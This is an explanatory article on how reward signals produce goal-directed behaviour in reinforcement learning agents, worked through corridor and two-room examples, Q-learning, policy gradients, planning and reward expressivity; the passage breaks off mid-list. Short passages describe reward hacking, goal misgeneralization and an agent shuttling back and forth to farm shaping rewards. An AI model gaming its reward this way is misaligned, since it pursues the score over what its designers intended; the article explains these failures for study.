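# How reward signals turn into goal-directed behaviour in artificial agents

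## What reward, goal and motivation mean for an artificial agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions rather than from being shown the correct ones. After the agent acts, it receives a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that tend to bring high numbers become more frequent. Engineers use this method to make robots walk and to train programs to play board games, and companies now also use it on large language models.

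Agents trained with reward signals often behave as if they had a purpose. For example, an agent may cross a maze to a particular corner, and find another route if a wall blocks the usual one. Yet the reward signal consists only of numbers, which contain no information about corners. Researchers can work out case by case how such numbers produce behaviour aimed at particular states of the world, sometimes by hand calculation and sometimes by looking inside a trained network. Explaining this requires some vocabulary first, partly because the everyday meanings of "reward", "goal" and "motivation" do not quite fit.

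### The loop of observation, action and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, divides the world into the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a single number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, along with a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The reward function is the rule that assigns rewards to what the agent does or the states it reaches. Many agents get only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image, which is usually called an observation.

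A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the possible states, the possible actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

The textbook's chapter on the subject, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, has a small example that is used repeatedly here. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. It can search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its dock to recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The chapter leaves most of the quantities as letters, and the table gives one possible set of values for them.

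| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| low | search | low | 0.7 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.3 | −3 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |
| either | wait | unchanged | 1 | 1 |

What the agent should maximize is not the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

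$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode (one self-contained run of the task) yields the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, in that order. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the return at the start is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2; without discounting, it would be 12. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

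A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, written $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there if the agent goes on following that policy,

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,],$$

and the value of an action, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards.

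Reward and value come apart quickly, and the robot shows how. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up:

$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,v(\text{high}) + 0.2\,v(\text{low})\,]$$

$$v(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.9\,v(\text{high})$$

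Solving the pair of equations gives a value of about 16.9 for a high battery and 15.3 for a low one. If the robot searches once on a low battery and then returns to the policy, the expected reward for that step is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, compared with zero for recharging. But the value of searching is only about 14.7, against 15.3 for recharging, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value will recharge despite the lower immediate reward.

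### Where the reward goes

The reward comes from outside the agent, even if a robot's reward circuit sits inside its casing. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, including the reward circuit, the motors and the sensors. The reward has to be beyond the agent's control because it defines the task. The agent may still know exactly how the environment computes its reward and find the task hard, as someone may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

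The word "reward" also misleads because in everyday use it can mean an object, such as a biscuit, while in reinforcement learning it means a signal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists distinguish the two, and suggest that "reward signal" would have been a better term for the number. In their account, a "critic" in the environment evaluates what the agent does and emits the signal.

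Strictly speaking, the learning algorithm receives the reward signal. In the simplest methods, called policy gradients, the current policy runs for a batch of episodes, the reward function scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to make the well-scored actions more probable. The online essay *Models Don't Get Reward* concludes that the network itself never encounters a reward. The network responds to situations with actions, and the algorithm alters it between batches.

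That is true of the simplest methods but less true of others. Readers of the essay pointed out that many systems also contain a learned value function, which the algorithm trains directly on the rewards and which often shares weights with the policy. A system that plans ahead may use predicted rewards to choose what to do. A decision transformer, a kind of sequence model, takes reward as part of its input, as the essay's author conceded. So whether an agent "gets" reward depends on how its engineers built it. Regardless of the design, if they freeze the weights after training, they can switch off the reward function and the agent will carry on as before. The agent may never receive another reward, and its behaviour has to come from whatever training left in the weights, which may or may not include a representation of reward.

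### Extrinsic and intrinsic motivation

Psychologists have long distinguished between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation. Extrinsically motivated behaviour aims at something supplied from outside, such as a prize, a high grade or a well-paid job, a definition that Barto and Şimşek adopt from psychology in *Intrinsic motivation for reinforcement learning systems*. Intrinsically motivated behaviour happens for its own sake. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Under some conditions, even hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat.

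For an artificial agent, extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are both numbers, but they serve different purposes. An extrinsic reward is given for an outcome that someone has set as the task, such as putting a can in the bin or winning a game. An intrinsic reward is given for behaviour that helps the agent learn, whatever the task turns out to be. For instance, it might be large in places the agent has seldom visited and shrink with every visit. Designers often use both. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common method as a weighted sum, in which a coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the balance.

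Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can both depend on things inside or outside the agent. Singh and colleagues note that food's appeal depends on an animal's hunger, while a puzzle's appeal depends on the puzzle. Intrinsic rewards also differ from learned ones. A sound that regularly precedes food becomes attractive because the animal has learned what it predicts. In an artificial agent, the value function captures such learned predictions, whereas a curiosity reward is present from the start. In two computational experiments, Singh and colleagues searched for the reward functions under which a learning agent does best on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. They found that both kinds of motivation could emerge from the same search, and concluded that no sharp computational line divides them. Rewarding behaviours vary continuously in how directly they serve fitness. The distinction is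 still useful for describing what a designer intended.

"Motivation" here means only that differences in value influence the agent's choices, so that it moves towards states with higher values. This does not imply that the agent feels anything.

### Two senses of "goal"

Suppose a runner judges every training session by the average pace on her watch. After a few months, she heads for flat roads on cool mornings almost without thinking. Both the pace and running on a flat road on a cool morning can be called her goal, in different senses. The pace is her success metric, the measure she uses to score each session. Being on the flat road on a cool morning is a target state, a condition of the world that she acts to bring about, and she came to aim at it because of the metric.

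The same distinction applies to the can-collecting robot. Its success metric is the reward function, which counts cans and rescues. Its target states are whatever its trained policy steers towards: a can in the bin and, when the battery is low, the dock. Docking earns zero reward, so the list of rewards does not mark it as desirable, even though an observer would see the robot reliably seek out the dock.

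Technical writing often doesn't distinguish between these senses. Sutton and Barto say that the agent's goal is to maximize the reward it accumulates, and their "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be described this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, likewise describe the reward function as representing an agent's goal in an MDP. This correctly describes the problem that the learning algorithm has to solve, but it doesn't settle which states the trained agent heads for, or make it true by definition that the agent is after reward. An agent might come to aim at its own score, but that would be a finding about that particular agent.

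De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, observes that in the standard theory, reward both updates the agent's estimates and is the quantity to maximize. He argues that in people and animals, different things fill these two roles. On his view, a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away it is, and evidence can mislead. If healthy eating is the thing worth pursuing but the signal responds to sugar, learning from the signal will not lead to the right values. This is a philosophical proposal about natural minds, not an experimental result. The sugar example still applies fairly easily to machines, because a designer's reward function can track the wrong thing in the same way.

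### Finding out what an agent pursues

Good performance in training is weak evidence of what an agent's target states are. One reader of *Models Don't Get Reward* illustrated this with a dog. Suppose a trainer writes the numbers 1 to 10 on the floor, asks the dog simple sums, and gives it a biscuit whenever it puts its paw on the right answer, but the answer happens to be 6 every time. The dog's perfect record would be explained equally well by its doing arithmetic or by its having learned to go to the 6.

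To tell the candidate goals apart, we can ask the dog a sum whose answer is 4. If it goes to the 6 again, we can rub out the 6 and write it somewhere else. A dog that follows the numeral has some sort of target, while one that walks to the old spot may have only a habit. The cases below use versions of the same test, in which we change the circumstances so that the candidate goals call for different actions, then see what the agent still pursues. Psychologists have done this with rats for decades. Abel and Ho describe a version in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old place gives evidence of a goal, because its behaviour has adjusted to the water's new location.

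Testing an agent in new conditions reveals something about its goals only if the agent stays competent. If a dog panics and runs off, its behaviour tells us nothing about its goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates agents that act incompetently in new conditions from agents that competently advance an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires that the agent could have carried out the intended goal in the new conditions. Even a clear result rules out only the goals that would have led to different behaviour under the change tested, and several others may remain possible.

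An agent's learned goal can differ from the goal its designer intended for two reasons. First, the reward function may not capture what the designer wants. If a maze robot gets +1 for escaping, zero otherwise and no discount, its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not encourage the speed the designer wanted. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game, an instance of what researchers call reward hacking. Second, the agent may learn the wrong goal from the right reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) stress that training on a reward function does not guarantee an agent that pursues what the function rewards, even when the function is exactly right. The agent may instead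 learn a different goal that earns the same reward during training.

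## How one delayed reward becomes a route along a corridor

A corridor of five squares is enough to show how an agent can learn to walk from one end to a reward at the other. The squares are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts each episode on square 1 and has two actions, left and right. If it goes left from square 1, it bumps into a wall and stays where it is. Entering square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns zero. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

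On squares 1, 2 and 3, neither action earns an immediate reward, so only a difference in value can make moving right the better choice.

### Working backwards from the goal

The can-collecting robot's values came from a fixed policy. To find the best possible values, we replace the fixed policy with the best action in each state:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_*(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\,]$$

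This is the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularized in the 1950s.

Nothing in the corridor is random, so we can solve the equation by starting next to the goal. From square 4, going right earns 1 and ends the episode, which makes it worth 1. Going left is worth 0.9 times the value of square 3, which can't be more than 0.9 because there is only a single reward of 1 to collect. So square 4 is worth 1, and the other squares follow:

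$$v_*(3) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

$$v_*(2) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

$$v_*(1) = 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$$

The values rise towards the goal, so an agent that looks one step ahead and picks the better neighbour will walk straight to square 5. Sutton and Barto point out that this short-sighted rule is optimal in the long run, because the optimal values already account for all later rewards. If the agent stores a value for each action, it doesn't have to look ahead at all. On square 3, for example, right is worth 0.9 and left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

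The slope in value comes entirely from the discount. With γ = 1, every square would be worth 1, and moving left would be worth as much as moving right, since the agent could always turn round and collect the reward later.

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires a complete description of the environment and enough computing power for every state. Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving it for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually approximate the solution from experience instead.

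### Learning the values one walk at a time

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm changes one entry:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\,]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The better-informed estimate combines the reward that has just arrived with the best value currently stored for the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the algorithm corrects. Using a later prediction to improve an earlier one is called temporal-difference learning.

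Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, all the entries start at zero, and the agent happens to walk right every time. In the first episode, the steps from squares 1, 2 and 3 bring no reward and lead to squares with a stored value of zero, so their prediction errors are zero. The step into square 5 has an error of 1, so the value of going right from square 4 rises to 0.5.

In the second episode, the step from 3 to 4 still brings no reward, but it now leads to a square worth 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and half of that gives square 3 a value of 0.225. The value of square 4 rises halfway from 0.5 to 1, to 0.75. The table shows how the values of going right change.

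| After episode | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| in the limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves back only one square per episode because the agent updates each square from the next square's value before that value has itself been updated. If the algorithm stored the first walk and replayed its steps from last to first, square 1 would get its value of 0.046 after a single episode. Another remedy, eligibility traces, keeps a fading record of recent steps so that one prediction error can adjust the values of several squares.

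Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it doesn't cover the neural networks of most modern agents. The corridor agent breaks two of the conditions, since it never goes left and its learning rate stays at 0.5. It still learns the best route because the corridor has no randomness to average out, and because the values for left, which stay at zero, are too low rather than too high.

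Once the values are right, all the prediction errors along the corridor are zero. If the reward then fails to appear, the last step has an error of −1. Sutton and Barto describe a similar pattern in monkeys that the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues trained to press a lever for apple juice. At first, many of the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light that came before the juice instead of at the juice. When the researchers added an even earlier cue, the firing shifted to that. If a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, activity in many of the neurons fell below its normal level at about the time the juice usually came. Dopamine activity matches prediction errors only approximately, since later research suggests that different groups of dopamine neurons carry different signals.

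The trained corridor agent reliably reaches square 5, and it still heads there if we start it on square 3. But its table holds eight numbers, one for each action on each of squares 1 to 4. None of them records where a step leads or what is at the end of the corridor.

### Strengthening whatever came before the reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without needing a table of values. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, waits until the end of an episode and then applies this rule to every action in it:

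$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and the last factor is the direction to change them to make the action more probable. The size of the change is proportional to $G_t$, the return that followed the action. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts that return back to the start of the episode, though many practical versions leave it out.

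In the corridor, the policy needs only one adjustable number per square, which sets the probability of going right. Suppose this probability starts at one half everywhere, and the agent's first walk is right, left, right, right, right, right. The reward comes on the sixth step. For each of the six actions, $\gamma^t G_t$ is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The mistaken step left from square 2 is therefore strengthened exactly as much as the later step right from the same square, and the two changes cancel.

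A single episode contains no information about which steps helped, so credit assignment requires comparing many episodes. A direct walk of four steps strengthens each of its actions with a weight of 0.73, compared with only 0.14 for a walk of twenty steps. Long walks contain more steps to the left, so over many episodes the probability of going right rises.

Sutton and Barto show that the average update points towards better performance, but individual updates vary a lot because the same policy can produce a short walk one time and a very long one the next. This noise slows learning. A common remedy is to replace $G_t$ with $G_t - b(S_t)$, where the baseline $b(S_t)$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the action. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the action probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so its contributions across actions cancel out on average.

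A good baseline for each square is the average return that the current policy earns from it. For an agent that moves at random, the average return from square 1 is about 0.275. Without a baseline, every walk that reaches the reward strengthens its first step, however long the walk is. With a baseline of 0.275, walks of up to 13 steps strengthen their first step and longer ones weaken it. Sutton and Barto tested REINFORCE on a different small corridor task and found that, averaged over 100 runs, a baseline made learning much faster. Some methods for training language models compute their baseline from a group of answers to the same question.

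Actor–critic methods replace the full return with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, so a prediction error again strengthens or weakens each action. The policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. Using the critic's estimates reduces the noise and lets the agent learn during an episode, but errors in those estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### A planner in the same corridor

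Q-learning and REINFORCE are model-free, since neither uses a description of how the corridor works. A model-based agent has such a description, which could list where each action leads from each square and the reward of 1 for entering square 5.

With this model, the agent can plan by simulating its options before it moves. Of the 16 possible sequences of four actions from square 1, only going right four times reaches the reward. That sequence has a return of 0.729, so the agent starts by moving right. Q-learning converges to the same number over many walks, while the planning agent calculates it when needed.

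An agent can also learn the layout before it has any reward to pursue. Sutton and Barto describe a 1929 experiment in which one group of rats explored a maze without food while another group found food in the goal box from the start. The first group seemed to learn little, but quickly caught up once food appeared. The psychologist Edward Tolman later interpreted such results as evidence that the rats had formed a "cognitive map". Similarly, a planner that had already explored the corridor while square 5 gave no reward could plan the whole route after a single reward there. In Q-learning, by contrast, the value of square 1 doesn't change until the fourth rewarded walk.

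Planning also has drawbacks. A simple search through every sequence of 20 left or right moves covers more than a million sequences, and a plan based on a faulty model can fail at the first step.

### When the reward disappears

The trained Q-learning agent and the planner both walk straight to square 5, so you can't tell them apart by watching. Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of control with a devaluation test. They make an outcome worthless to an animal, without letting the animal's own actions lead to the devalued outcome, and then check whether its behaviour changes.

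To run the test in the corridor, we add a door beside square 1 that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. We let both agents learn about the door, but neither uses it because going right is worth 0.729. We then remove the reward from square 5 and inform both agents of the change.

The planner changes one entry in its model, so every plan that ends on square 5 now has a return of zero. It immediately stops walking there and takes the door. The Q-learning agent has no entry for what square 5 contains, so it can't store the new information. Its stored values are still 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so it heads right.

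The agent has to unlearn the route the same way it learned it. The first unrewarded walk lowers the value of square 4 to 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The second lowers square 3 to 0.675, and the third lowers square 2 to 0.709. Square 1 doesn't change until the fourth walk, which lowers it to 0.683. Assuming the agent still never goes left, it makes eight unrewarded trips before the value of setting off falls below 0.3 and it takes the door. If its engineers had switched off learning after training, it would keep walking to square 5 forever.

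Adams and Dickinson ran an early version of this test with rats in 1981, as Sutton and Barto recount. The rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets, and afterwards injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the lever came back, disconnected from the pellet dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though they had never been sick after pressing it. The usual explanation is that they combined what they knew about the lever, that it brings pellets, with what they knew about the pellets, that they cause illness. Some psychologists argue instead that model-free processes could account for the results.

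In a follow-up experiment in 1982, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Devaluing the reward sharply reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second, which suggests that the second group's pressing had become a habit.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals have both kinds of control and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. Early on, the planner is more reliable because it combines short-term predictions that need little experience. Later, the stored values become accurate, while the planner's estimates still contain errors from its model and from the shortcuts that make planning feasible. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a model-free learner with a planner in simulated agents searching for a hidden target,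 and weights the two according to their prediction errors. The agents learned faster than standard ones and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty. They also had a third component that learned to approach or avoid certain radio cues, so the improvement may not come from the mixture alone.

Abel and Ho suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour may be that goals combine flexibly with new knowledge about the world. By that standard, the planner has square 5 as a goal, while the Q-learning agent has a habit of going there. The habit is still fairly flexible, since it works from any square in the corridor, but the agent can't adjust to a change in the outcome until it has experienced that change itself, usually several times.

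### Search guided by learned values

Stored values and planning can also work together. Suppose a corridor agent looks only two steps ahead and uses stored values to judge the squares where its search ends. From square 1, the search gets no further than square 3. That square's value is 0.9, which discounts to 0.729 over two steps, so the agent goes right even though its search found no reward.

An agent can plan and still act partly out of habit. If we tell this agent that the reward is gone, it updates its model but keeps the old stored values, so it still walks to square 3. Its search reaches square 5 only from there, and because the model now predicts no reward at square 5, the agent gives up the route.

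AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used this combination to master chess, shogi and Go. Its only reward comes at the end of a game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program has the exact rules as its model, but chess games are far too long for it to search every line to the end. To judge unfinished games, it uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result.

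Before each move, AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations through a growing tree of positions, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of its average estimated result from earlier simulations and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves the network rates as probable and shrinks as more simulations try the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program generally plays the move that the simulations tried most often.

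AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Training moves the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, and its value estimates towards the actual results of the games. As the network improves, it strengthens the search, which then provides better training examples. The result at the end of a game so comes to influence the opening, much as the reward on square 5 came to influence the first step from square 1.

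MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also had to learn its model. One part of its network turns observations into an internal state. Another predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action, and a third estimates the value of a state and the best moves in it. Training only requires the predictions of rewards, values and moves to be accurate, so the internal states don't need enough detail to reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at its three board games without using their rules in its search, and it also learned to play 57 Atari video games.

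In both programs, the search looks for moves with high estimates, which may not lead to high reward. AlphaZero's search encounters a true result only when a simulated line reaches the end of the game. In MuZero's search, even the rewards are predictions. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, a powerful search will be good at reaching it. The game's actual reward can correct the mistake in later training, but it can't affect the move about to be played. A network can also learn to plan without any built-in search, as a later case shows.

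### Finding the reward in the first place

So far, the Q-learning agent has found square 5 because it happened to walk right. An untrained agent has no reason to go right and can only move at random, because all its values are zero and every prediction error is zero until the first reward arrives. REINFORCE without a baseline also learns nothing before then, because it multiplies each update by a return of zero.

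We can work out how long that takes on average. From square 1, the agent goes right half the time and bumps into the wall half the time, so it needs two steps to reach square 2. From square 2, it takes one step and has an even chance of ending up back on square 1. In that case it needs another two steps to return, and then has to start again from square 2. If $h_k$ is the average number of steps needed to get from square $k$ to the next square, then

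$$h_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_{k-1} + h_k), \quad \text{which gives} \quad h_k = h_{k-1} + 2.$$

The four stages therefore take 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps on average, or 20 in total, compared with 4 for an agent that knows the way. In a corridor of $n$ squares, the average total is $n(n-1)$ steps, which is 90 for ten squares and 9,900 for a hundred.

Many tasks are much harder than a corridor where a wrong step sets the agent back only one square. Suppose that any step left sends the agent back to square 1. To reach the reward, it now has to go right four times in a row, which takes a random agent 30 steps on average. If it needed 20 correct steps in a row, it would take about two million. With more actions to choose from, it would take even longer. Researchers call a reward that an agent encounters this rarely a sparse reward.

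An agent still needs to explore after its first success. If it finds the door, worth 0.3, before it finds square 5, and then always picks the action with the highest stored value, it will keep using the door forever. A common solution, called ε-greedy, is to choose a random action a small fraction of the time. In a long task, however, these occasional random steps are unlikely to add up to a completely different route.

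Setting all the initial values too high works better in the corridor. If every action starts with a value of 1, each unrewarded step lowers the value of the action just tried, so untried actions look better by comparison. Curiosity rewards have a similar effect in larger environments. For tasks with a specified target, an algorithm can relabel a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up.

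A designer could also give the agent a small reward for each step to the right, so that it no longer has to find square 5 by accident. But if that reward is too large, an agent that maximized its return would never finish. At 0.3 per step to the right, walking from square 3 to the end has a return of 1.47, while shuttling between squares 3 and 4 forever has a return of about 1.58.

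## A two-room task that no simple reward function can express

In the corridor, the designer wanted the agent to reach square 5 and could express that goal with a reward of 1 for entering the square. It is harder to say whether designers can translate every goal into rewards.

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) made the stronger claim that all the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, serve to maximize reward. On this view, a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent could acquire most or all of them by trial and error.

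An article in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called this claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) made a more specific objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They doubted that the reward should be a scalar (a single number). Silver and his co-authors had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. According to *Scalar reward is not enough*, they also regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and his colleagues dispute that.

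It is hard to determine what intelligence in general can be achieved using a single number as the reward, but we can check every possible reward function in a small enough task.

### Two rooms and two recordings

Suppose a museum robot works in two rooms, starting in room 1. At each step it plays one of two recordings, A or B, then moves to the other room regardless of which one it played. The curator wants visitors who follow the robot to hear both recordings and doesn't mind which one plays where.

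If the robot's choice depends only on the room, it has four possible policies. AB plays A in room 1 and B in room 2, and BA does the reverse. AA and BB play the same recording in both rooms. The curator accepts AB and BA and rejects the other two.

We now look for a reward function that gives both acceptable policies a higher value than both unacceptable ones. The reward may depend on the room and the recording, so we have four numbers to choose. Researchers call this a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest step.

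The robot is in room 1 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in room 2 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, regardless of what it plays. If it plays $x$ in room 1 and $y$ in room 2, its value from the start is

$$V(xy) = r_1(x)\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) + r_2(y)\,(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \cdots) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The value is a sum of one term per room. Adding the values of AB and BA uses each of the four rewards once, and so does adding the values of AA and BB. Hence

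$$V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).$$

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can achieve that.

The same conflict appears in room 2 alone. Recording B there must earn more reward than recording A for AB to beat AA, but less for BA to beat BB. The table shows three attempts with γ = 0.9.

| A reward of 1 for | AB | BA | AA | BB |
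|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in room 1 and B in room 2 | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| A in either room | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | 0 |
| any recording in either room | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The curator can still get acceptable behaviour, since the reward in the top row makes AB the best policy. But that reward ranks BA below both policies she rejects, although she likes BA as much as AB. No Markov reward can express her preferences, unlike in the later case of a racing boat, where the problem is a badly written reward.

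### How far the impossibility extends

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues used a two-state task with the same goal to prove a general theorem. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. Alice can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the set if all the policies in it tie for the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. Theorem 4.1 shows that for some environments and some sets, no Markov reward function does this. The theorem also covers tasks that Alice describes by ranking policies or sequences of steps.

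Not every environment has such a set. In a world with a single room, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving those actions a reward of 1 and all others 0. The informal version of the theorem in Abel and Ho is therefore too strong, because it covers every finite environment.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help the curator, because the equation above holds for any γ. Abel and colleagues found that changing how the rooms connect doesn't help either. Any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering its value at any step. Changing BA in one room produces AA or BB, which are supposed to be worse, so BA would already have to be optimal. The same argument applies to AB. But if both are optimal, then A and B are equally good in each room, which makes AA and BB optimal too.

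Another task that no simple reward function can express is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever it is. The agent may always go left or always go up, but a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others is unacceptable.

Requiring the acceptable policies to tie can be stricter than a designer needs. If the curator objects only to BB, rewarding A in either room, as in the middle row of the table, ranks the other three policies above it, with values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 against zero. If she required those three to tie, BB would have to tie with them. But the looser standard doesn't help the curator who accepts only AB and BA, since the equation rules out any reward that ranks both above AA and BB, whether or not they tie.

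Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random and ran an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the policies within a set became less alike. We can infer little from these proportions about how often the problem arises in practice, because designers don't pick their goals at random.

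### Letting the reward depend on the previous action

A reward function can express the task if the reward can depend on the previous recording. Suppose the robot earns 1 whenever it plays a different recording from the last one, and 0 otherwise. AB and BA then earn 1 at every step after the first, a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while AA and BB earn nothing.

The room alone no longer fully describes the state, because the next reward also depends on which recording the robot played before. A Q-learning agent that sees only the room has a single Q-value for playing A in room 2, but that action earns 1 after B and 0 after A. If we add the previous recording to the state, the reward is Markov again. The best policy is then to start with either recording and afterward play whichever one the robot didn't just play.

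The extra memory matters for the reward and for learning stored values, but the behaviour doesn't need it. A robot that sees only the room can still play AB. REINFORCE could teach it this, since that method needs only the return that follows each action.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that two other ways of writing goals can express the same ranking of the four policies when the starting room is random. One is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly. The other is linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the agent eventually reaches the dock". A Markov reward can often rank three policies from best to worst, but temporal logic can't if neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, because each policy then either satisfies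 the statement or doesn't.

### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. Because chance may play a part, the preference also has to rank gambles over histories. It has to satisfy five axioms, of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used all but the last in their theory of rational choice:

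1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z with the same odds.
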